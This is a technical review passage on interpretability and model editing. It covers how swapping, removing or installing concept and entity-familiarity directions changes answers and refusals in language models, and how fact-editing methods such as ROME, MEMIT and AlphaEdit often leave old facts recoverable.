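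The J-lens directions are also only a small part of how the model represents a hidden concept. For 90 questions, the researchers estimated the concept's direction by averaging activations from different prompts that implied it. They split this direction into a part that up to 25 J-lens directions could reproduce and a remainder. The J-lens part accounted for roughly 10 to 15 percent of the direction's variance, yet swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61 percent of trials. Swapping the much larger remainder did so in 28 percent. When the researchers also held the J-lens part at its original value, so that the new concept couldn't spread into it, that figure fell to 6 percent. Someone editing the model could therefore replace most of a concept's representation, measured by variance, and still usually get the old answer.

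### Four ways to turn Canada into Australia

Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, compared several edits on a model that reads images as well as text, Qwen3-VL-8B. In one example, they showed it the Canadian flag and asked for the capital of the flag's country. The hidden step is "Canada", and replacing it with "Australia" should change the answer from Ottawa to Canberra. They used four operations:

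| Operation | Change to the activation |
|---|---|
| PairSwap | Exchange the amounts of "Canada" and "Australia", as in the spider example |
| AbIn (ablation and injection) | Delete the component along a set of Canada directions, then add the average of a set of Australia directions |
| SubRep (subspace replacement) | Replace the component along both sets with the matching component from a run on the Australian flag |
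| FullRep (full-state replacement) | Replace the whole activation with the one from the run on the Australian flag |

The sets let an edit cover more of a concept than its name. Some contain other forms of the name, such as "Canadian" for "Canada", and translations. Huang and Wang built others by repeatedly choosing the token direction that best explained the remaining difference between the activation for one country and those for other countries. For Canada, this search picked up "maple".

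After PairSwap, the model said the flag was Australia's but still gave Ottawa as the capital. SubRep with 25 directions per country changed both answers. In tests on 50 flags, SubRep redirected nearly every question about a capital with only five directions per country from the search. The broadest set of name forms redirected fewer than half, even with roughly eight directions per country. Changing a concept's name can therefore work for a question about the concept itself but fail when the model has to use the concept in a further step.

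The results for AbIn show why deletion and installation need separate measurements. As the sets from the search grew, AbIn suppressed the old capital more strongly but produced the new capital less often, because the new answer also became less likely. Averaging may be part of the reason. A plain average gives "Australia" no more weight than any loosely related token in the set. The average also tends to be short, since 25 perpendicular unit vectors have an average of length 0.2. AbIn scales its addition to the size of the deleted component, which may offset some of this. SubRep instead copies the proportions that occur when the model is shown the Australian flag.

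FullRep produced the intended answer every time in the tests that included it. It is a useful check that the target answers were reachable, but it does little to isolate the concept because it copies everything else in the activation too. Both SubRep and FullRep require a matching input that already makes the model represent the new concept. Such an input is easy to get with a second flag, but much harder to get when the editor wants behaviour that the model has never shown.

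Huang and Wang also tested whether the model needs the country directions at all. They asked the same question about the capital with a plain grey image in place of the flag, and the model could not answer correctly. Copying the country component from the flag run into the grey run, using 35 directions from the search, restored the correct capital in about 85 percent of cases. When they instead copied the grey run's component into the flag run, most answers stayed correct. The component both restored the answer in the grey run and proved necessary in the flag run in only 15 percent of cases. The model evidently had other ways to get from the flag to the capital, so a component can be enough to install an answer without being the only thing that supports it.

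That seems to conflict with the results of Gong and colleagues, whose deletion removed the old answer from the top ten in most trials. But they set the component to zero, while Huang and Wang gave it the value from a grey image, which may disturb the model less. The two studies also used different models and inputs, so comparing them doesn't show how much the choice of value matters.

With still longer chains of reasoning, some replacements produced an answer that matched neither the original concept nor the intended one. Huang and Wang asked the model for the code of an international airport serving the capital of the flag's country, and used SubRep to change Denmark to Jamaica. The answer should have changed from CPH (Copenhagen) to KIN (Kingston), but the model answered SIN (Singapore). Across 40 longer questions of this kind, replacing both the country and the capital produced more of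 the intended answers than replacing the country alone.

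## Features that can be removed but not installed, and the reverse

Huang and Wang could often restore a model's answer naming a capital city by copying in the country component, although removing that component left most answers unchanged. Che and Li ran both removal and installation tests on how models decline to answer questions about unfamiliar things. A direction for familiarity was easier to remove than to install in Gemma, and the reverse was true in Llama.

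In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues had earlier found parts of a model that track familiarity. They asked Gemma 2 2B for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They searched the model's activations with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions chosen from many thousands. Each direction, together with its strength in the activation, is called a *latent*. One latent was active almost only on known names, such as the film "12 Angry Men", and another almost only on unknown ones, such as "20 Angry Men".

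When the researchers strengthened the unknown-entity latent in the chat version of Gemma, the model declined nearly every question. Strengthening the known-entity latent made it invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent basketball player. Deleting the unknown-entity direction from every weight matrix that could produce it made the model decline much less often. But the strengthening added a vector about twice as long as the whole activation, and the deletion covered the whole model, so neither edit shows what the latent does at one place in the model and at its normal strengths.

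### Copying a value from one question to another

Che and Li paired each question about a known entity, $c_0$, with a question of the same type about an unknown one, $c_1$. They recorded the feature's value on each, $Z_0$ and $Z_1$, and copied the values across. Let $Y(c, z)$ be 1 if the model declines question $c$ when the feature has the value $z$, and 0 if it doesn't, and let $\mathbb{E}$ stand for the average over all pairs. The *natural contrast* is how much more often the model declines the unfamiliar questions when nobody edits anything:

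$$\Delta_{\text{nat}} = \mathbb{E}[Y(c_1, Z_1) - Y(c_0, Z_0)]$$

Installation writes the unfamiliar value into the familiar question. Che and Li divide the resulting rise in declining by the natural contrast, which gives the installation fraction:

$$\rho_{\text{install}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[Y(c_0, Z_1)] - \mathbb{E}[Y(c_0, Z_0)]}{\Delta_{\text{nat}}}$$

Removal writes the familiar value into the unfamiliar question. The removal fraction is the resulting fall in declining, divided by the same contrast:

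$$\rho_{\text{remove}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[Y(c_1, Z_1)] - \mathbb{E}[Y(c_1, Z_0)]}{\Delta_{\text{nat}}}$$

A fraction of 1 means that copying this one value changes the model's behaviour as much as changing the entity does. Removal here overwrites one natural value with another instead of setting it to zero, which avoids the problem that zeroing caused in attribute erasure.

*Downstream rescue* measures how much of an effect passes through the feature. The editor changes an earlier layer so that the model declines less often, then restores the feature's original value in a later layer while leaving the first edit in place. If $Y_U$ is the result with the first edit alone and $Y_{U+R}$ the result with the feature restored as well, the recovered fraction is

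$$\rho_{\text{rescue}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[Y_{U+R} - Y_U]}{\mathbb{E}[Y(c_1, Z_1) - Y_U]}$$

### Opposite results in Gemma and Llama

Che and Li tested the two published latents but got their clearest results from directions they fitted themselves. For each model, they took the difference between the average activations for known and unknown entities. They edited this direction at layer 15, on the last token of the entity's name. The first four rows of the table show how often each model declined.

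| | Gemma 2 2B (148 pairs) | Llama 3.1 8B (400 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar question, unedited | 30.4% | 30.0% |
| Familiar question, unfamiliar value installed | 37.8% | 70.0% |
| Unfamiliar question, unedited | 58.1% | 74.75% |
| Unfamiliar question, unfamiliar value removed | 41.2% | 71.75% |
| Natural contrast | 27.7 points | 44.75 points |
| Installed | 7.4 points (0.27) | 40.0 points (0.89) |
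| Removed | 16.9 points (0.61) | 3.0 points (0.07) |

The 95 percent intervals for installation and removal don't overlap in either model, so the difference is unlikely to be noise. Neither test can replace the other. In Llama, the direction appears to account for nearly all of the model's declining in the installation test, but appears to hardly matter in the removal test. In Gemma, it appears less important in the installation test than in the removal test.

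After the removal, Gemma stopped declining 28 of the 148 questions about unknown entities and began declining 3 others. The grader did not check whether the answers were correct. But an entity counted as unknown only if the model had got every tested fact about it wrong, so most of the answers that replaced refusals were probably invented.

Both tests worked for grammar. A model should continue "The nurse" with "is" and "The nurses" with "are". In Pythia, a model with 70 million weights, Che and Li edited a published set of 147 latents, spread over six layers, that help it choose the verb. Their score, the singular verb's logit minus the plural verb's, averaged −3.21 after plural nouns and 4.10 after singular ones. Installing the singular values after a plural noun raised the score to 3.71, and installing the plural values after a singular noun lowered it to −2.85. Each change was about 0.95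 of the difference between those averages, and rescue recovered 0.88 of the effect of an earlier edit, so the choice of verb evidently depends almost entirely on these latents.

### Why one test can fail where the other works

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the mismatch with a circuit in which two components feed a third. For example, suppose a model has two signals for whether an entity is unfamiliar, and an editor can reach only one of them. Whether the editor tries to remove or install unfamiliarity, one signal ends up with its familiar value and the other with its unfamiliar value, so the model's behavior depends on how it combines them.

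| How the model combines the signals | Install one signal in a familiar question | Remove one signal from an unfamiliar question |
|---|---|---|
| It declines if either is present | It declines, so installation works | It still declines, so removal fails |
| It declines only if both are present | It still answers, so installation fails | It answers, so removal works |

The measured rates fit this picture quite well. With mixed signals, Llama declined 70.0 percent of questions after installation and 71.75 percent after removal, both close to its rate for unfamiliar questions without any edit. It behaves roughly as if either signal were enough to make it decline. Gemma declined 37.8 and 41.2 percent, closer to its rate for familiar questions, as if it needed both signals to decline.

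Redundancy may explain part of what happens in Llama, but probably not all of it. If either signal were enough, restoring the direction should bring back nearly all of the declining that the earlier-layer edit removed. That edit cut declining by 12.5 points, and restoring the direction recovered only 3.25 of them (26%). Gemma recovered 1.4 of 14.9 points (9%), which is less surprising if it needs several signals together.

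The second signal could be the same information at another position in the text. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) avoided ablation for this reason when they studied a model's personas in *Many Are My Names*. In a preliminary check, ablating a single latent rarely changed the behaviour they already knew was tied to it. They suggest that related latents can carry the same content and that the model can recover it from other tokens.

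Che and Li found a similar pattern in a control experiment on refusal. They fitted a direction in Gemma from prompts that differed only in an instruction to answer or to refuse. Setting the component along this direction to its average refusal value at one layer and one token raised refusals by 29 points. Setting it to the average answering value there lowered them by only 6 points, and setting it to zero lowered them by 5. But ablating the same direction at every layer and position lowered refusals by 45 points, so a weak result from removal at one place doesn't show that a direction is unimportant. The wider edit added both layers and positions, so we can't tell which mattered more.

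Later layers can also make up for what an edit removes, which researchers call self-repair. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines a well-studied example in the small language model GPT-2. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads, which are components that move information between positions, are largely responsible for writing the name. The correct name normally leads the wrong one by 2.57 logits, and removing all three heads reduces the lead by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects added together. When the researchers removed the three main heads but held the identified backups at their original outputs, the lead shrank sharply, which shows that the backups' response had been preserving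 the answer.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found such compensation in several model families and sizes. It was usually incomplete and varied a lot between prompts, sometimes overshooting the original effect. An edit that looks weak on average may work well on some prompts and have the opposite effect on others.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the compensating parts already counteract the main component in the unedited model, so the compensation may not be a reaction to the edit. Suppose a neuron adds 10 to the score of the correct answer and a later component offsets 3 of that, leaving a total of 7. If an edit neutralises the neuron, the later component has nothing to offset, so the total falls by 7 rather than 10 and the neuron looks less important than it is.

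They tested this in four models that had to judge statements true or false. In each, one or two neurons carried a little over half of the total effect. The researchers varied the value of these neurons gradually and measured how much a later component supported the correct answer:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is 1 at the neuron's normal value, −1 at its value for the opposite answer, and 0 halfway between. "Own" is the later component's contribution at the halfway point, and a negative $\gamma$ means the component opposes the neuron. Of 81 later components, 68 changed reliably with the neuron's value, and 52 of those opposed it. Lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ also predicted the results at intermediate values fairly well. This is good evidence that the opposition exists before the edit, at least for this task.

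A straight-line counterweight can't by itself explain the difference between Gemma and Llama, because it weakens installation and removal equally. It could contribute if one kind of question lies closer to the point where the model starts declining to answer, because the same push would then change many answers in one direction and few in the other.

### Natural values and strong steering

The published latents had much smaller effects in these tests than strong steering had suggested. Installing the unknown-entity latent's natural value in Gemma transferred 0.12 of the natural contrast, and removing it eliminated 0.07. For the known-entity latent, installing transferred 0.05 and removing eliminated 0.20. All four results were compatible with no effect. Yet when Che and Li repeated the published steering on 400 questions about unknown entities, it raised the rate of declining to answer from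 33 to 79 percent.

They then varied the strength of the unknown-entity latent directly. On unedited questions its strength never exceeded 31.7, but steering raised it to about 118.

| Edit | Strength | Where | Change in declining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published steering | about 118 | From the last token of the name to the end of the prompt | +46.0 points |
| High value | about 118 | Last token of the name | +12.0 points |
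| Natural value | about 15.5 | Last token of the name | +1.5 points |

The published steering used a higher dose and edited more tokens, so the comparison between 46 and 1.5 points mixes two differences. At a single token, the higher dose accounted for 10.5 points. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from editing more tokens, though the published steering was tested on a separate sample of questions. The interval for the effect at the latent's natural value runs from −1.2 to 4.2 points, so the latent may have a small effect at that strength, but far smaller than steering suggests.

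Che and Li also checked whether the edited token lacked the useful information. They asked Gemma about the same thing under a common name and a rare one, such as the game *Battlefield Play4Free* and its abbreviation BFP4F. Accuracy was 11.2 points higher with the common name. Copying the whole activation at the name's last token from the common-name question into the rare-name question recovered 10.6 points, so the useful information was at that token. Copying only the known-entity latent changed accuracy by −0.2 points, so the latent didn't carry that information.

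Natural-sized edits can also fail because they change only one layer. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, studied steering vectors for simple tasks such as translating English into Spanish. The vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. Shortened to natural length, they achieved less than 2 percent of the effect of copying the right activations through all later layers. Copying exactly the activation the model would have at one layer, without changing the later layers, also did almost nothing.

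Small edits can work when the model keeps a value in a known place. Shih and colleagues trained models to write down the current state after each step of a puzzle, then changed one hidden part of that state in the activations. Qwen calculated the next step from the changed state 80 percent of the time in one version of the puzzle and 91 percent in another. When the researchers changed the next move, the result changed with it, so the edit had installed a state that the model used rather than just a preference for one answer.

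An activation can be unnatural as a whole even when one feature has a natural value. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proved that steering almost always produces activations that no prompt could produce. Che and Li acknowledge that copying one feature's value can also create a combination that never occurs in real text. Their tests usefully rule out extreme strengths, but don't guarantee that the model is working normally.

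Strong steering remains a practical way to control a model. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) steered the newer Gemma-4-12B along a familiarity direction at a single layer. Pushing towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals on well-known entities from 24 to 100 percent, and pushing towards "familiar" lowered them on unknown entities from 73 percent to zero. The second result fully meets the goal of someone who only wants fewer refusals, but it doesn't show how much the model normally relies on the direction, or whether its new answers are true.

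A direction that detects familiarity perfectly can still have the wrong effect when used for steering. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) used the difference between average activations to separate real from invented entities without error in Gemma 2 2B. Adding that direction made the model refuse less often and invent more. Che and Li built their Gemma direction in a similar way and got modest effects of the expected kind, but they read it from the entity's name rather than the end of the prompt.

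### How the editor writes the value

Che and Li's results come from models with 70 million to 8 billion weights, and their familiarity edits touched one layer and one token. Larger models, or edits in other places, could behave differently. Even with the same model and latents, the way an editor writes a value can change the result.

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which measures how strong each latent is in an activation, and a decoder, which turns those strengths back into an activation. For the grammar latents, Che and Li first changed the activation along the decoder's directions by the difference between the requested and current strengths. Because latents overlap, the encoder's measurements of the edited activation didn't exactly match the request. In a second method, they searched for a change that would make them match.

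| Method | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write along the decoder's directions | 0.946 | 0.951 | 0.877 |
| Match the encoder's measurements | 0.799 | 0.981 | 0.560 |

The second method matched the requested strengths thousands of times more closely than the first but installed less of the behaviour. The model's later layers use the activation itself, not the encoder's measurements. Testing only removal would have missed the problem, because removal hardly differed between the methods. Only counting correct verbs after installation would also have missed it, because the methods produced the right preference in 229 and 230 of 232 cases. However, the average logit error was 0.60 with the first method and 1.48 with the second.

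## Rewriting a fact in a language model

The edits to familiarity and grammar lasted only while extra code ran alongside the model. Fact editing changes the model's weights instead. A developer might use it to make the model name a company's new chief executive rather than the old one.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME (rank-one model editing), and many current methods descend from it. ROME represents a fact as a subject, a relation and an object. In "The Space Needle is in Seattle", the subject is the Space Needle, the relation is location, and the object is Seattle. ROME keeps the subject and relation and changes the object, for example to Paris.

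### How ROME writes a fact

To find where a model retrieves facts, Meng and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion weights) on 1,000 factual statements. They then scrambled the subject's name with random noise, which lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Keeping the noise, they restored one activation at a time from the clean run. Restoring an activation in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Most of that effect came from the layer's feed-forward part, which processes each token separately, rather than from attention.

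The feed-forward part contains two tables of weights. The first helps produce a list of numbers $k$, and the second, $W$, turns that list into the output $v = Wk$. ROME treats the second table as a key-value store, in which $k$ identifies the subject and $v$ carries the model's stored information about it.

To get the key $k_*$ for the Space Needle, the editor puts the name after 50 short random texts and averages the results. The editor then searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model continue "The Space Needle is in" with "Paris". A second term in the search keeps the model's continuations of "Space Needle is a" close to the originals, so that the tower remains a tower. The last step changes the table:

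$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

The first bracket is the difference between the new value and the current one. The matrix $C$, estimated from Wikipedia text, describes which keys are common, and the formula uses it to change the values for those keys as little as possible. Multiplying the new table by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The added table is a rank-one matrix, meaning a single column times a single row.

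Suppose, as an invented example, that each key and value has two numbers and that $C$ is the identity matrix, so it has no effect. The Space Needle's key is (1, 0), and the table returns (5, 0), which later layers decode as Seattle. The editor wants (0, 5), for Paris, so the gap is (−5, 5). After the edit, (1, 0) returns (0, 5), while a subject with the key (0, 1) keeps its value. But a subject with the key (0.6, 0.8) overlaps with the Space Needle's key by 0.6, so its value moves by (−3, 3), part of the way to Paris.

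This procedure does not check whether the model can also retrieve "Seattle" from elsewhere. The edit changes one table in one layer, and other layers may still supply the old answer. ROME also works in only one direction, so changing "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" requires a second edit.

Meng and colleagues presented ROME as a tool for studying how models store knowledge, not as a practical way to update them. Its successor MEMIT edits thousands of facts at once across several layers. AlphaEdit, a later successor, restricts the changes to directions that existing knowledge hardly uses.

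### A contest that both answers can lose

For any one question, an edited model can produce the old answer, the new answer, both or neither.

| Old answer | New answer | Invented reply about the Space Needle | Outcome for this question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gone | Present | "It is in Paris." | Replacement |
| Present | Absent | "It is in Seattle." | The edit has no visible effect |
| Present | Present | "It is in Paris, near downtown Seattle." | Installation without removal |
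| Gone | Absent | "It is in Chicago." | Erasure without replacement |

The usual success score doesn't distinguish between these outcomes. Meng and colleagues built a test set called CounterFact from 21,919 false statements, and counted an edit as successful if the new answer became more probable than the old one. Suppose an edit is meant to replace "Seattle" with "Paris", and the edited model gives "Chicago" a probability of 0.40, "Paris" 0.02 and "Seattle" 0.01. The edit counts as successful, although the model will probably write "Chicago".

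ROME itself did much better than this on the sentences it edited. In GPT-2 XL, the new answer was more probable than the old one in 100 percent of cases, by an average of 97.9 percentage points. On rephrased sentences, it was more probable 96.4 percent of the time, and the average margin was 62.7 points. With an older method called KE, the new answer was more probable on 75.4 percent of rephrased sentences, but the average margin was only 14.6 points, so KE's score is a much weaker guide to what the model would write.

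*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) scored the same edits both by this contest and by whether the model's output exactly matched the new answer. For 2,000 MEMIT edits to Qwen2.5-7B from Wiki-Counterfact, the success rate was 90.1 percent by the contest and 58.0 percent by exact matching. For another method, EMMET, it was 62.6 and 10.8 percent. If "Paris" beats "Seattle" but isn't the most likely answer, "Seattle" can't be the most likely answer either, so roughly a third of the MEMIT edits seem to have produced neither answer. This reasoning is strict only for one-token answers, since a longer answer can also fail by being partly right. The gap between the two scores also depends on the questions. On a version of CounterFact, it was only 4.6 points for MEMIT in Qwen and 1.4 in Llama-3-8B.

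Some researchers now report stricter scores. *Resolving UnderEdit & OverEdit with Iterative & Neighbor-Assisted Model Editing* (2025) separates "success", which requires the new answer to score higher than the original, from "accuracy", which requires it to be the most likely next token. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) reports that adding ordinary task instructions to the prompts lowered the performance of every method tested. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) has the model write a short continuation and checks it for both answers. This can distinguish replacement from erasure, although the continuation is only as long as the longer of the two answers. But *EngramEdit*, a method from October 2026, still counts a CounterFact edit as successful when the new answer scores higher than the original.

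### The old fact under the new one

The most common failure in fact editing may be that the edit adds the new answer but leaves the old one in the model. This is the reverse of erasing a concept without replacing it.

The most direct evidence comes from *One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026). The researchers edited three models with ROME and MEMIT, then looked for a small set of weights whose removal would undo the edits. For each model and method, they trained one mask on many edits at once. The mask is a list of positions in the edited table to set to zero. They then applied each mask to edits it had not been trained on.

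The masks removed between 4.5 and 15.3 percent of the weights in the edited layer. On the unseen edits, the original answer became more probable than the new one in 68 to 82 percent of cases. This is the usual test of an edit in reverse, and it compares only those two answers. On a stricter test, the model's top prediction matched that of the unedited model in 60 to 78 percent of cases. A single mask that works for hundreds of unrelated facts is very unlikely to contain their answers. The answers must have survived elsewhere in the model, so these edits mostly suppressed the original answers and installed new ones.

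Holmov and colleagues think that edits succeed by writing an unusually strong signal, and that attention in later layers responds to it too much. Before editing, GPT-2 XL gave its answers an average probability of only 0.045, but after ROME it gave the new ones 0.866. When the researchers applied the mask during editing, the success rate fell from 98 to 38 percent, so the edits depend heavily on the masked weights.

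The strong signal can also damage the model. ROME raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 17.8 to 44.5, which means the model became much worse at predicting ordinary text. The mask lowered perplexity to 25.7. The damage was far smaller in the other two models.

### Questions that use the fact as a step

An old fact that survives an edit matters most when answering a question depends on it indirectly. *Enhancing Multi-hop Reasoning through Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Model Editing* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model edited to name Joe Biden instead of Barack Obama as president. The model answers "Biden" when asked for the president, but may still answer "Michelle" when asked for the president's wife.

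The Retain Score measures how much of the old fact remains after an edit. It is the old answer's logit minus the average logit, divided by the standard deviation of all the logits. After ROME edits to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, the model gave more old answers and fewer new ones to multi-step questions when the Retain Score was higher. This correlation alone doesn't show that the leftover fact causes the errors, because the model may have learned some facts better than others.

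KELE edits a fact and also tries to remove what remains of the old answer. It works like ROME, but its search for the new value adds a penalty whenever the old answer still ranks near the top. The published version, *KELE* (2025), tests the method on 3,000 sets of edits, using questions that take two to four steps to answer. One set makes the music manager Lou Pearlman a citizen of India and makes Taloga the capital of India. When asked for the capital of Pearlman's country, the model should then answer Taloga instead of Washington.

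The table shows the percentage of questions that received each answer, averaged over three ways of prompting. The last column is calculated by subtraction, assuming no reply counted as both.

| Model and edit | New answer | Old answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, unedited | 5.5 | 35.2 | 59.3 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 9.1 | 27.4 | 63.6 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 14.6 | 18.4 | 67.0 |
| GPT-J, KELE | 16.4 | 13.3 | 70.4 |
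| LLaMA-2 7B, unedited | 7.7 | 48.4 | 43.8 |
| LLaMA-2 7B, ROME | 14.0 | 37.3 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-2 7B, MEMIT | 17.1 | 33.8 | 49.1 |
| LLaMA-2 7B, KELE | 19.0 | 27.4 | 53.6 |

The old answer is more common than the new one in every row except KELE on GPT-J. When LLaMA-2 reasoned step by step after ROME edits, it gave the old answer to 50.5 percent of the questions and the new one to 17.8 percent. On direct questions from CounterFact, ROME and KELE both score at least 99.9 percent in both models, so the usual test doesn't distinguish them.

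KELE reduced the old answers, but much of the difference went to answers other than the intended one. Compared with ROME on GPT-J, old answers fell by 5.1 points and new answers rose by only 1.8. On LLaMA-2, old answers fell by 9.8 points and new ones rose by 5.0. A stronger penalty in GPT-J reduced the old answers further, but the new answers stopped increasing or became rarer. The edit begins to look like erasure without replacement, although these models also gave neither answer to about half of the questions before any edit.

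The 2024 preprint reported a much larger gain for GPT-J, with 24.0 percent new answers under KELE against the same 14.6 percent under ROME. The published KELE figure is 16.4 percent, so the GPT-J results are rather weak evidence that erasure improves multi-step reasoning. Zhang and colleagues also mention earlier work which found that models sometimes go straight from a multi-step question to a remembered final answer, a problem that editing the middle fact would not fix.

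### Contexts that bring the old answer back

Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call an edit superficial when the model gives the new answer to a plain question but returns to the old one in certain contexts. They edited Llama-3-8B to name Donald Trump instead of Joe Biden as president. The edited model completed "The President of the United States is" with "Donald Trump", but it answered "Joe Biden" when they put the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" before the same prompt.

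The experiments covered seven editing methods, three models and three kinds of added text. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B returned to the old answer after edits that scored 100 percent on the usual test.

| Method | Wikipedia summary of the old answer | Old answer repeated | Question naming the old answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 55.0% | 61.7% | 38.4% |
| MEMIT | 52.8% | 40.2% | 37.2% |
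| AlphaEdit | 72.5% | 68.2% | 34.5% |

Xie and colleagues built the test set from cases already known to show the problem, so these rates don't apply to edits in general. The added text also states or describes the old answer, so the model may sometimes be copying from the prompt rather than recalling a stored fact.

They traced the old answer's return to two places. In the earlier layers, the added text weakened the new answer at the subject's last token without building up the old one there. Later, certain attention heads brought information about the old answer to the end of the prompt, where the model chooses the next word. This is consistent with the model either recalling the old answer or copying it.

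Switching off those heads in Llama after ROME edits lowered the old answer's average probability from 57.2 to 35.6 percent, but raised the new answer's only from 16.5 to 20.7 percent. The remaining 17 points went to other answers. Across all six reported combinations of model and editing method, the old answer lost 16 to 25 points and the new one gained 3 to 14.

### Negation and true-or-false questions

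Liu and colleagues asked whether an edit installs a fact or just a link between a name and a word. One of their examples changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. An edited model should complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", and "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with something else.

The experiments covered nine methods, two models and four sets of questions. Some reversed the procedure, editing a model with the "is not" sentence and testing it with the "is" sentence. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B wrote the new answer after MEMIT edits. Only the first column of figures should be high.

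| Question set | Edit "is", test "is" | Edit "is", test "is not" | Edit "is not", test "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 98.2% | 69.4% | 81.5% |
| ZsRE | 95.5% | 87.0% | 83.5% |
| MQuAKE | 96.7% | 60.0% | 79.0% |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 77.5% | 6.2% | 43.6% |

ROME's design may explain why this happens. The key comes from the last token of the subject's name, and this kind of language model computes that token's activation before it processes the "is" or "is not" that follows. The edit therefore inserts the same value in both cases, and only later layers can take the negation into account.

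Liu and colleagues say that every method collapses on all four sets, but their results don't fully support that. On Wiki-Counterfact, Llama produced the new answer after "is not" in less than 9 percent of cases with each of the nine methods, so an edited model can handle negation under some conditions. Their tables also don't show how often unedited models complete the negated sentence with the same answer they give without the negation, so some of the failures may come from a general weakness with negation that has little to do with editing.

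The second test asked the edited model whether a statement such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English" was true. On CounterFact, Llama wrote the new answer in 98.2 percent of cases after MEMIT edits, but called the matching statement true in only 64.6 percent. In Qwen, the figures were 93.4 and 37.3 percent. After AlphaEdit edits, they were 95.6 and 76.5 percent in Llama and 86.0 and 31.2 percent in Qwen, so AlphaEdit did better than MEMIT on the second test in Llama but worse in Qwen. A reply of "false" could mean that the old fact survives, but the model might also reject the new statement for other reasons. The results do show that an edit can change which word the model writes without changing its judgement of the same claim.

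Researchers who work on editing accept much of this criticism. In a progress report on the field, Yao, Chen and colleagues write that AlphaEdit scores 91 percent on rephrased questions in Llama-3-8B, but that edited models still produce unsatisfactory text in practice. They find that when a question involves the new fact indirectly, as part of a story or a chain of reasoning, the model often returns to the old answer or gives a confused one. They conclude that the field needs harder tests and better methods, whereas Liu and colleagues doubt that the basic approach can work.

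### Edits that spread and edits that fade

Changing a fact should also change whatever follows from it, which researchers call the ripple effect. If Lyon became the capital of France, the Eiffel Tower would no longer be in the capital. *KnowledgeSmith* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions about economics, physics, history and biology, arranged from broad concepts to specific details. It compared AlphaEdit with ReLearn, an unlearning method, on 13 models with 1 billion to 123 billion weights.

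Editing often changed related facts that should have stayed the same, especially when the edited fact concerned a broad concept. Unlearning usually had the opposite problem and changed little beyond its target. More training data did not reliably help, and could make an edited model contradict itself. So an edit that changes who the president is may fail to update who the president's wife is, and still change other related facts by mistake.

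Edits can also fade when somebody fine-tunes the model, which means training it further for another purpose. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) tested this on several models. In one experiment, they made 1,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-2 with AlphaEdit, then trained the model on unrelated commonsense questions using LoRA, which trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. The new answer was more probable than the old one in 99.1 percent of cases before this training, but in only 52.4 percent afterwards.

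The same procedure left the edits in GPT-J intact, at 98.4 percent before and 99.7 percent after, so fading depends heavily on the model. On ZsRE, AlphaEdit's success rate in Llama-2 fell from 93.2 to 50.5 percent. This rate measures only how often the model gives the new answer, so it doesn't show whether the model went back to the old answer or began to say something else.

### Teaching the change instead of writing one word

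Several later methods deal with the old fact explicitly. *CoME* (2025) combines editing with unlearning of the outdated fact, although its CounterFact score still measures only whether the new answer is more probable than the old. *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (2026) describes training a model on invented news articles that explain how the new answer replaced the old one. A second model checks that each article supports the new answer, calls the old one wrong or outdated, and doesn't confuse the two. These articles also state what is no longer true, whereas ROME's search rewards only the new word after a given sentence.

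*Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) embeds each new fact in a story and trains the model on questions that require reasoning with that fact. Adding the stories improved results on every dataset and with every training method tested. When the researchers added the facts in five batches, performance on the earlier batches declined gradually but didn't collapse.

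## Erasing a concept from an image generator

Many tests of fact editing record whether the old answer has gone but not what the model wrote instead. With an image generator, anyone can see what the model produces instead. If a developer erases "church" and a user then asks for a church, the picture may show a factory, an odd-looking church or coloured noise.

### From a prompt to a picture

Most of the generators in these experiments are diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion. They start from random noise and clean it up over about 50 steps. At each step, a network predicts the noise in the current image, and the software subtracts part of it. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, one per token, which the network uses at every step.

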